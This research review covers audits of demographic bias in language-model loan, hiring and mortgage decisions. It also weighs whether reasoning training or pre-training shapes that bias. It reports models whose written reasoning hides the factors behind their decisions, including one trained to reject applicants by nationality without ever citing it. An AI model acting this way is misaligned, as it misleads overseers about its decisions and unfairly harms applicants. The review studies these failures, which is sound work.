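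Arcuschin and colleagues also tested hiring decisions for only one occupation. A model that favours women for a software job may not favour them for a nursing job.

The loan results matter most for the question of training. Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by about 2 to 3 points. These five include Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1, which their developers do not market as reasoning models. If a model favours women on loans after reinforcement learning for reasoning, that training isn't necessarily the cause, because models without it can have the same bias.

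### English proficiency and formal tone

The other six findings concern language. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved loan applications in flawless English more often than the same applications with errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. The Gemma models also preferred a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers in hiring.

Arcuschin and colleagues then tested these attributes on the tasks where the pipeline had not found them. Formal tone had no significant effect in hiring, and Spanish had none on loans. English proficiency had a small, unverbalized effect on loans, but in hiring its effect was 21.5 points and the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. This difference makes sense, since an employer can reasonably care about a candidate's English, whereas a lender has little reason to.

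These language effects complicate the claim that the models favour minorities. The pairs change one attribute at a time, but an immigrant who applies for a loan may have both a foreign name and imperfect English. A model could favour the name but penalise the grammar, leaving the immigrant worse off than a native speaker with the same finances. An auditor would have to vary both attributes together to find out whether this happens.

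### Grok's open mentions of race

Grok 4.1 Fast has only three biases on the list, partly because it often mentions demographics openly. In its reasoning about a university applicant called Shanice, it inferred from her name that she was probably from an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". It cited race in 67.5% of its answers to the original admissions files, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On loans, it sometimes mentions demographics only to dismiss them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline counts even a dismissal as a citation, so it can drop an attribute that Grok's reasoning explicitly rejects.

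Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models and write that its underlying biases still exist. Its answers in admissions support the first claim. But of the 30 attributes listed for at least one other model, 27 are missing from Grok's list, and only 10 of those are missing because Grok mentions them. The other 17 had no significant effect. In hiring, Grok's reasoning regularly cited 26% of the attributes on the original resumes, which isn't much more than Claude Sonnet 4's 21%.

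The claim that the biases still exist is harder to support. The pipeline drops often-cited attributes before measuring their effects, so the audit shows that Grok mentions race in admissions, but not how much race changes its decisions. The audit would give the same result for a model that mentioned race but whose decisions did not depend on it.

### Mortgage applications that state the applicant's race

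An earlier audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), found large effects against Black applicants. It used 1,000 real applications from the records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers added scores of 640, 715 and 790. They paired each score with a Black and a white applicant, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 prompts in total.

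The prompt listed facts about the loan, including the applicant's race. It limited the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to a 1 or a 0 for approval and an interest rate, so the model could not reason in writing first. The model recommended approval for 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the Black ones, an effect of 8.5 percentage points, and interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. By the paper's estimate, being listed as Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score.

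The effect was larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the difference in interest rates was 0.47 percentage points. On an average mortgage of $334,000, that rate difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

Other attributes had smaller effects. GPT-4 Turbo approved Hispanic applicants 1.2 points less often than applicants with no stated race, and 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds. It approved women 0.5 points more often than men, but this difference was not statistically significant. The audits therefore conflict mainly on race.

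Bowen and colleagues gave the same task to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All of them recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 0.07 to 0.47 percentage points. The approval decisions varied more:

- The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved Black applicants 32 points less often, and the 2024 version 8 points less often.
- GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4 Turbo, had no significant approval gap.
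- Claude 3 Opus approved Black applicants 9.8 points less often when it answered. It gave a usable answer for almost every white applicant but for only 74% of the Black ones, and often wrote that it was uncomfortable deciding when race was included.
- The two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap.

The effects are not clearly smaller in newer or larger models. Results for a single model also varied over time. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment three months later, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points. That 5-point change is larger than most effects in the seven-model audit. A researcher who tests two models months apart through a company's servers could easily mistake such a change for an effect of training.

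The researchers also checked whether the higher interest rates might reflect real differences in risk, using 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' true credit scores and later payments. GPT-4 Turbo recommended similar rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances when the prompt left out race, but rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers when it included their true race. The actual lenders had charged the two groups similar rates after the same adjustments for finances, and Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in late payments, but it does not support the idea that the model's higher rates reflected a real difference in risk.

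Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" before each question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, and it also lowered the approval rate for white applicants by 4.2 points.

### Mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods

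Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, but they may well include the neighbourhood. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this case on four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, a finance-adapted version of it, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

The researchers built 8,373 counterfactual pairs from real loan applications in five US states. Each pair contained an application with its original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a version that replaced it with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the share of minority residents, the neighbourhood's income relative to the area, and the applicant's own finances. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons.

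Three of the four models denied applications clearly more often when the neighbourhood was a minority one than when it was white. Averaged over the five states and three minority groups, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for the finance model, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% when the neighbourhood was changed to a white one.

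These gaps would probably be smaller for a lender's full pool of applicants with complete files. Real lenders had denied all the source applications, and all came from minority neighbourhoods, so they were weaker than typical applications. Bowen and colleagues found that racial gaps were largest for weak applications. The prompts also had no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

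The other problem is that the paired neighbourhoods could differ slightly in income as well as in racial makeup. Agarwal and colleagues chose the white neighbourhood with the closest relative income and accepted a difference of up to 10%. If the white neighbourhoods tended to be a little richer, income explains some of the gap. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps. Testing pairs that differ only in the share of minority residents would show whether it does.

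#### Reasons for denial

Even when a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority one. Mistral is the most striking case because its decisions were almost the same for both versions. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white version. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of the minority denials and 7.7% of the white ones. An applicant who is given "Other" as a reason can't tell what to fix or dispute.

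Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both versions. An audit that compared only approvals and denials would have missed these differences. These reasons come after the decision, however, so they are closer to an explanation of it than to a chain of thought.

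#### Instructions against bias

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three instructions against bias, and none reduced it in every model. The most explicit was that the neighbourhood's demographics must not influence the decision. It cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly increased Qwen2.5's. Asking the model to act as a fair lending examiner increased Llama 3.1's gap to 14.1 points. A general instruction to be fair and follow the law increased Qwen2.5's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

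That general instruction also made the models' use of vague reasons more unequal. Each of the four models was tested on 15 combinations of state and minority group, for 60 comparisons in total. The models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of the 60 comparisons without the instruction and in 35 with it.

These results are much less encouraging than those for GPT-4 Turbo, possibly because small models follow such instructions less well. The placement of the instructions may also explain the difference. Bowen and colleagues put theirs directly before each question, whereas Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, the general instructions that come before the user's request. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format different from the one that Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had been trained on, and they acknowledge that this could have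 weakened the effect of the system message. The two audits don't show when a one-sentence instruction will remove a bias, so a lender can't assume that it will.

### Why the audits disagree about race

The mortgage audits and the seven-model audit differ in the decision they study, how the prompt signals race, which models they test and the form of the answer. Tamkin and colleagues' test of Claude 2.0 is a useful fourth case because it shares features with both.

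| Audit | Decision | Signal of race | Form of the answer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Loans, hiring, admissions | Stated or implied by a name | Written reasoning, then a decision | Favours minorities |
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 kinds of decision | Stated or implied by a name | Yes or no | Favours non-white people |
| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgages | Stated, or implied by a name or city | Approval and interest rate | Against Black applicants |
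| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgages | Neighbourhood | Decision, then reasons | Against minority neighbourhoods |

The way race is signalled is the explanation that has been tested most directly. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same applications with stated race, with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, and with cities that have many or few Black residents. The approval gap fell from 8.5 points with stated race to 1.3 with names and an insignificant 0.3 with cities. The gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 percentage points to 0.10 and 0.06. In the seven-model audit, decisions favoured minorities whether ethnicity was stated or signalled by names. The signal therefore seems to affect the size of the effect but not its direction. Neighbourhoods could still have a different effect, because they also carry information about property values, and Agarwal and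 colleagues did not compare them with stated race.

**The model's age and size.** The models in the seven-model audit are newer than those in the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, and most are probably much larger than the four small open models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on both loan tasks, with opposite results. In a side experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues found that it approved applicants described as Black 5.0 percentage points more often than those described as white. In the mortgage audit, two versions of it approved Black applicants 8 and 32 points less often. Both experiments stated the applicant's race, so neither how race was conveyed nor the model's generation can easily explain the reversal. The cause must be largely the task, the prompt or the form of the answer, unless the side experiment used a version that behaved very differently.

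GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in writing on the loan task but gave only an answer on the mortgage task, so reasoning might have caused the reversal. None of these audits tested this by running the same prompts with and without reasoning. Two other results suggest that reasoning is at most part of the explanation. Claude 2.0 favoured non-white people although it gave only a yes or no. Karvonen and Marks, who used the same resumes as the seven-model audit, had already found the same gender and race biases. Their effects were 6 to 12 points for direct answers and smaller with written reasoning. In hiring, at least, reasoning seems to shrink the effect without changing its direction.

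The type of decision may explain the difference, since both audits that found effects against minorities used mortgage applications. Racial gaps in American mortgage lending are well documented, and a model trained on text about them could have learned to associate Black applicants with denials and high rates more strongly for mortgages than for other decisions. The format may matter too, since both mortgage audits presented the application as a list of fields, while the loan task used a short letter from the applicant. This explanation fits all four rows of the table, but it is a guess made after seeing the results, and none of the four audits gave the same applicants to the same model in both formats.

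Arcuschin and colleagues suggest a different explanation for their results. Safety training may have taught models to avoid bad outcomes for marginalised groups, and the models may now overcorrect. They say they have no direct evidence for this, and that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. The mortgage results are a problem for the simplest form of this idea, because OpenAI had also used human feedback to train the models behind ChatGPT, and most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested still disfavoured Black applicants. If overcorrection is real, it must be stronger in newer models or affect only some decisions.

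A fairly simple experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would give the 6,000 mortgage prompts to a few of the 2025 models, asking for only an answer in one run and for written reasoning in another. It would then repeat both runs with the same applicants requesting personal loans instead.

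## The view that reinforcement learning shifts which attributes matter

The lending and hiring audits compared finished models from different developers, so they can't isolate the effect of one stage of training. Arcuschin and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, running their loan audit on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One is QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from their main audit, which they label RLVR. The other is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard chat model, which they label SFT. Both were built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the differences between them to post-training.

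The pipeline reported three unverbalized biases for each model. The table gives their effect sizes in percentage points.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | – | +2.2 |
| Minority ethnicity | +2.5 | – |
| White ethnicity | −2.8 | – |
| Minority-sounding name | – | +2.2 |
| Majority race | – | −2.0 |
| Formal tone | +2.3 | – |

QwQ-32B and the instruct model both favour minority applicants, but they differ in their other reported biases, which are towards women for QwQ-32B and towards formal writing for the instruct model. The average effect size is similar, at 2.1 points for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for the instruct model.

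Arcuschin and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning may shift which attributes affect decisions without removing the effects, and that it does not make the model more open about them. They base the second inference on the filter rate, the share of significant effects that the pipeline removed because the model cited the attribute as a reason. The rate was 97.2% for the instruct model (104 of 107 attributes) and 97.0% for QwQ-32B (96 of 99). If training had made QwQ-32B more open, its reasoning should have cited a larger share of its biases than the instruct model's did.

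### What the filter rates count

The filter rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the 99 attributes for QwQ-32B don't appear to be significant effects. The loan audit started with 152 attributes, and Arcuschin and colleagues list elsewhere what happened to them in QwQ-32B's run:

- The pipeline dropped 53 because the model routinely cited them on the original applications.
- It dropped 71 more because the model cited them when its decision changed.
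- It found no significant effect for 25.
- It reported 3 as unverbalized biases.

The 99 "significant" attributes match all those left after the pipeline dropped the first 53. The 96 that the model supposedly cited would then include 25 with no significant effect.

Leaving out those 25 gives 71 of 74, or 96%, but even this figure is doubtful. The pipeline dropped 70 of the 71 after the first 200 applications, when an attribute needed a *z* of about 12.3 to count as significant. To reach that, at least 152 of the 200 pairs would have had to flip, all in the same direction. A few attributes, such as a very low credit score, might flip that many pairs, but surely not 70 attributes.

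If the instruct model's rate comes from the same kind of count, the two rates are 1 − 3/107 and 1 − 3/99. They are nearly equal because each model has three findings out of about a hundred attributes, so they provide no information beyond the fact that both lists have three entries. The same calculation gives rates between 95% and 98% for the other six models in the loan audit.

A more informative figure is the share of all 152 attributes that the pipeline dropped because the model cited them, either on the original applications or when a decision changed. This was 82% for QwQ-32B and between 84% and 87% for the other six models, so QwQ-32B doesn't stand out as more open. But any loan officer would mention many of these attributes, such as income and debt, so the figure is weak evidence of how open the models are about race or gender. The comparison with the instruct model doesn't include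 this breakdown.

Arcuschin and colleagues also report that the instruct model cited the attributes on its own list in 0.2% of its responses. QwQ-32B cited those on its list in 5.3% of its responses to the versions with the attribute and 1.2% of its responses to the versions without it. For the racial biases that both models have, the rate was 0.3% for the instruct model and 1.3% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B appears slightly more open by these measures, but the rates are tiny. With 250 discordant pairs, for example, 1.3% is about three responses and 0.3% is about one.

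### Reasoning models and planted cues

An earlier experiment by Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models admit that a cue in the prompt changed their answer, and found a much larger difference in openness. *Faithfulness* here means how well the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer.

They first asked a model multiple-choice exam questions, then repeated the questions with a cue pointing to a particular answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning indicated that the cue had influenced the answer. To count, the reasoning had to suggest that the model would otherwise have answered differently, not just repeat the professor's opinion.

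One question asks which culture was previously known as the temple-mound builders. Without the cue, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, correctly answers "Mississippian". When the professor prefers "Hohokam", it switches to that answer. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice, which counts as admitting the cue. In another, it only asserts that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, which does not count.

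DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. The rates vary a lot by cue, and the table shows them for four cues.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
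| A black square next to the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model's output mentioned that the question had changed its answer. The 59% result is therefore one of the more favourable cases for reasoning models. They still did better than other models on most cues, even when Chua and Evans also penalised outputs that wrongly said a cue had changed the answer.

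Chua and Evans compared QwQ-32B-Preview with a Qwen chat model of 72 billion parameters, more than twice its size, while the loan audit compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Chua and Evans's results therefore don't show how the two models in the loan audit would differ on planted cues, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same pair.

#### Why reasoning training might help

Chua and Evans suggest that the type of reward explains the difference. Developers have usually trained chat models with reward models that score the whole response, including the reasoning. A reward model has no information about whether a cue changed the answer, so it may penalize an honest admission as confusion or an invented fact. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize the admission. Mentioning the cue may even help the model answer correctly, because it can then weigh the professor's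 expertise against the other evidence.

To test part of this idea, researchers had GPT-4o score how well responses followed instructions, comparing responses that gave the same answer to the same question but differed in whether they admitted the cue. Excluding draws, the response without the admission scored higher in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote the responses. Choosing the shorter response also favored the one without the admission, 69% to 82% of the time. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that the developers haven't released.

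Another of their results suggests that supervised fine-tuning on the right examples can make a model somewhat more open, even without reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model acknowledged the professor's influence 48% of the time, while Llama's own chat version almost never did. It acknowledged the black square's influence only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

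Researchers at Anthropic tested the effect of training more directly in 2025. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement levelled off before faithfulness was complete. This fits the idea that rewarding correct answers encourages some openness as a side effect, but it also suggests that more of the same training won't make models completely faithful.

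The Anthropic team also measured a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, lower than Chua and Evans's. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test and got 74.8%. It attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of an admission and possible changes to the model. Because estimates for this one model range from 39% to 75%, a planted-cue rate means little apart from the cues and the judge used to measure it.

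*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer and whether that reasoning is sufficient to support it. Standard RLVR could raise accuracy without improving either measure. Both measures improved when the researchers added them to the reward or first fine-tuned the model on a small set of expert reasoning. Accuracy and faithfulness are therefore separate targets, though training for one sometimes helps the other.

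### Why natural biases may be harder to admit

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that their results probably differ from those of Chua and Evans because planted cues and applicants' names influence a model in different ways. A planted cue is a sentence that points to a particular answer, so the model can treat it as evidence and write down that it did so. An applicant's name doesn't point to an answer, so it can affect the decision only through an association the model learned in training, which the model may be unable to recognise. Chua and Evans themselves name artificial cues as a main limitation of their study.

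Models may also be more likely to mention an influence if it is socially acceptable. Chua and Evans speculate that this is why models report following a professor's opinion more often than they report changing an answer after being asked "Are you sure?". A loan officer can reasonably defer to an expert, but can't openly approve a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity.

The planted cues changed reasoning models' answers in about 10% to 30% of questions, while chance and small changes in wording changed them in only 1% to 5%. Most of the switches therefore had a cause that the model could have reported. In the loan audit, by contrast, a large share of the discordant pairs probably arose by chance.

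Model A, the invented example used earlier to explain effect sizes, had 205 discordant pairs, of which 130 favoured the attribute and 75 went against it. If the attribute only helps applicants, chance explains the 75 and roughly as many of the 130. The attribute then accounts for only about 55 of the 205 flips, or 27%. A model that cited the attribute in all 55 of those cases and in no others would still be below the pipeline's 30% limit, so the pipeline would report the bias as unverbalized. That limit can't sensibly be compared with the 59% for DeepSeek-R1. However, the actual citation rates for the two Qwen models are far below 27%, so chance flips don't explain why those rates are so low.

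Chance is not the only reason a model's reasoning can omit a demographic factor that affects its decisions. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller Qwen chat model to approve Canadian loan applicants and reject American ones. After training, about 99.5% of the model's decisions followed nationality, which leaves almost no room for chance flips, yet its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The reward depended on the decision and the format of the response, so it did not directly penalise the model for mentioning nationality.

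### How Alibaba trained the two models

The labels SFT and RLVR suggest that each model had one kind of training, but both had several. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes three steps for the instruct models:

1. SFT on more than a million examples.
2. DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, mainly in areas such as mathematics, code and logic. Answers that passed quality checks, such as running the code or matching a known solution, were the preferred ones.
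3. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, but with a learned reward model scoring the answers.

The "SFT" model therefore also had preference training based partly on verifiable answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

QwQ-32B's training also combined rule-based verifiers with a general reward model, according to Alibaba (2025). VentureBeat reports that supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with automatic checks, then a second reinforcement learning phase that added general reward models. If Chua and Evans are right about reward models, that second phase could have undone some of the openness gained in the first.

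The two models are also better thought of as separately trained versions of one base model than as the same model before and after RLVR. Alibaba writes that it built QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B, and Arcuschin and colleagues take this to mean the base model. If so, QwQ-32B never went through the instruct model's training. The instruct model's preference for formal writing might come from its own SFT examples, in which case QwQ-32B might never have had that preference for reinforcement learning to remove.

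The report on Qwen2.5 suggests another explanation for the missing gender effect. One criterion for the reward model's data is "debiasing", meaning that responses should be free of bias on gender, race, nationality and politics. Training with this reward model may have reduced a preference for women in the instruct model. The difference between the models would then come from how Alibaba trained the instruct model, not from verifiable rewards in QwQ-32B. This explanation is incomplete, because the same criterion covers race and the instruct model still favours minority applicants by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

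Conciseness is another of the criteria. In Chua and Evans's test, the shorter responses were usually the ones that left out the cue, so a reward for brevity could make a chat model less open even if nobody wanted it to hide anything.

Even a clear difference between the two models could therefore come from the SFT examples, the reward models, the verifiable rewards or the habit of reasoning at length. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows that SFT may be enough to produce a difference. It used questions about social stereotypes to compare the same instruct model with another Qwen2.5 descendant, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without further reinforcement learning. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer, the fine-tuned model was less accurate on average than the instruct model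 (91.7% against 98.7%) and more biased (a bias score of 5.2 against 1.0). When the text did contain the answer, the fine-tuned model was more accurate (95.4% against 89.7%) and less biased (1.2 against 3.7).

### Testing the difference between two models

A bias that the pipeline finds in one model but not in another may be equally strong in both, because the pipeline lists only effects that passed a significance threshold. To show a shift, an auditor has to test the difference between the two models' effects.

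Suppose an audit measures a preference for women of 2.2 points in one model and 1.2 points in another. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.57 points, as in the example of model A. The first effect has a *z* of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001, so it passes the threshold of 0.0005 for an audit with 100 attributes. The second has a *z* of 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.04, so it doesn't. The audit reports a gender bias in the first model only. The test for a difference, however, gives

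z = (Δ₁ − Δ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = (0.022 − 0.012) / √(0.0057² + 0.0057²) ≈ 1.2

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two models had the same bias. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with no shift and with a shift larger than the original effect.

This formula treats the two estimates as independent. If both models decide on the same applications, an auditor can estimate the difference more precisely by subtracting one model's contribution to the effect size from the other's for each pair of versions. If the models tend to flip on the same applications in the same direction, some of the random variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.81 to 0.67 points and *z* rises to 1.5, which is still not significant.

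Two models with the same bias will often have different lists. In this example, an estimate must reach about 2.0 points to pass the threshold. If the true effect is 2.0 points in both models, each has a 50% chance of passing, so half the time the audit will report the bias in exactly one of them. The six effects in the Qwen comparison are between 2.0 and 2.8 points, so several of them may have only just passed.

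The comparison also leaves out the most important number, the instruct model's gender effect. If that effect was zero, the difference would be 2.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors in the example above. That would be fairly good evidence of a shift, though weaker because the researchers singled out gender after seeing the results. If the effect was 1.2 points, there would be almost no evidence. The same problem applies to QwQ-32B's missing effect of formal tone.

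#### Reasons for a missing attribute

The racial biases show that an attribute's absence from a model's list can mean little. Both models favour minority applicants, but no racial attribute appears on both lists. QwQ-32B's list has minority-sounding names and majority race, while the instruct model's has minority ethnicity and white ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly treat these as versions of the same bias. If a racial bias can be significant in one version and missing in another, the absence of a gender bias from the instruct model's list could be equally unimportant.

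Repeated audits of a single model also produce different lists, as the five runs on Gemma 3 12B showed. Two of the runs listed minority ethnicity and four listed formal tone, so of the ten possible pairs of runs, six differ on minority ethnicity and four differ on formal tone. An auditor who mistook two of these runs for audits of different models would therefore report a shift more often than not.

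Some of this variation comes from how GPT-4.1-mini edits the applications. For one gender attribute in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring test with rewritten pairs, for example, Gemma 3 12B preferred women by 2.0 points with the first two sets of pairs and by 0.2 points with the third. This error would largely cancel out in the Qwen comparison if both models received the same pairs.

An attribute can also be missing because the pipeline never finished testing it. In QwQ-32B's loan run, the pipeline stopped testing 23 attributes early because they seemed unlikely to reach significance. The main results list formal tone as "not significant" for QwQ-32B, but that category also includes attributes that the pipeline stopped testing or didn't test.

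Arcuschin and colleagues don't explain why gender is missing for the instruct model. If the pipeline dropped it because the model cited gender as a reason, both models might favour women. QwQ-32B would then have stopped disclosing an existing bias rather than developed a new one.

### Evidence from other models

One pair of models on one task can't establish a general effect of reinforcement learning, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest study, *Monocultural Biases* (2026), tested an Olmo model's hiring decisions at four stages of training: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Age bias worsened significantly with SFT and hardly changed in the two later stages. Demographic attributes also explained slightly more of the variation in the model's decisions after SFT (an increase of 1.2%), but DPO reversed most of that increase (0.9%).

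These results don't suggest that RLVR changes which attributes matter, at least for age. They are more relevant than the Qwen comparison in one respect, because each version was trained from the previous one. But the final version is a chat model, whereas QwQ-32B was trained to reason at length. A longer run of reinforcement learning could have a larger effect.

Results from studies of generated text are mixed. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories about people with a given occupation and education. The model became more likely to make the person female with each stage of post-training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), by contrast, a smaller Olmo model's scores on a test of stereotypes barely changed during RLVR.

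*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ways of training models to reason and found that GRPO-style reinforcement learning increased stereotyping the most, especially when the prompt included a generic attempt to bypass safety training. Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger increase in toxic text. If this carries over to decisions about people, reinforcement learning would add to existing biases as well as rearrange them. But a model that agrees with a stereotype under an adversarial prompt won't necessarily treat loan applicants differently, and the loan audit found that QwQ-32B favours the groups that stereotypes usually disadvantage.

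### A direct test of the view

The Qwen comparison shows that a model can still favour women and minority applicants by about two points after extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while almost never citing gender or minority status as a reason. QwQ-32B's effects passed a strict threshold on their own, so this result doesn't depend on the instruct model. There is also no sign that QwQ-32B became much more open about these effects, although the results on planted cues might suggest it would. It is a reasonable hypothesis that reinforcement learning shifted the biases, but the published numbers don't establish it.

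A direct test would train two copies of one saved model on the same mathematics and code problems. One copy would get RLVR with no reward model. The other would get SFT on written solutions, to separate the effect of the reward from that of learning to reason at length. Researchers would need to repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, since two runs of the same method may also differ slightly in bias. Olmo 3 would be a good starting point because it is openly documented.

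The researchers should decide in advance which attributes to test, such as gender, ethnicity, formal tone and English proficiency, and report every effect. They should also leave out early stopping and the verbalization filter, and test whether each effect changed from the starting model.

Such a test needs more data than the loan audit's 2,500 pairs. With the standard errors from the example above, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a single attribute requires about 12,700 pairs, and correcting for testing four attributes raises this to about 18,000. The researchers could instead sample several answers to each of the 2,500 pairs, which would work nearly as well if most of the variation comes from the model's randomness rather than differences between applications.

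To measure how openly the model's reasoning reports what influenced a decision, researchers should report how often it cites each attribute when the decision changes, alongside the share of changes that the attribute can plausibly account for. They could also plant cues in some of the same loan applications, such as a note that a senior colleague recommends approval. If RLVR made the reasoning more likely to cite the colleague's recommendation when it affected the decision, but no more likely to cite ethnicity when that did, this would explain why the two lines of research have conflicting results.

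The view would gain strong support if, consistently across seeds, the effects of some attributes grew and those of others shrank in the copies trained with RLVR but stayed the same in the copies trained with SFT. If both kinds of training caused the same changes, the cause would more likely be long reasoning or the mathematics and code used in training. If neither changed the effects by more than a fraction of a point, the biases would have to come from an earlier stage.

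## The view that pre-training sets the bias and later stages barely move it

If reinforcement learning did not create or shift the two-point effects in QwQ-32B, they came from an earlier stage. Pre-training is the obvious candidate because it uses far more data than any later stage. On this view, a model learns its biases from patterns in ordinary text, and SFT, preference training and RLVR leave them roughly as they are.

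### Stereotype scores from the first step to the last

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Their main test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The researchers calculate how probable each sentence is under the model, without having it answer any questions. They adjust for length and count how often the stereotyped sentence is more probable. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference.

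The score was 0.461 before training, 0.549 after 10,000 steps, 0.581 after 130,000 and 0.597 at the end of pre-training, after about 1.9 million steps. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. By then, the score had completed 88% of its rise.

After that, it hardly moved. The table begins with the last checkpoint before post-training and includes the four types of stereotype that changed most.

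| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Before post-training | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,677 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Gender | 320 | 0.622 | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| Nationality | 216 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 0.484 | 0.409 | 0.419 | 0.409 |

The stereotyped sentence was more probable in 1,002 pairs before post-training and in 1,001 after it, because changes across types of bias nearly cancelled out. The count rose by a total of 26 in five of the ten types, including 11 for gender and 10 for nationality, and fell by a total of 27 in three others, including 19 for race. An auditor who looked only at the overall count would miss that the model became more stereotyped about gender and less so about race.

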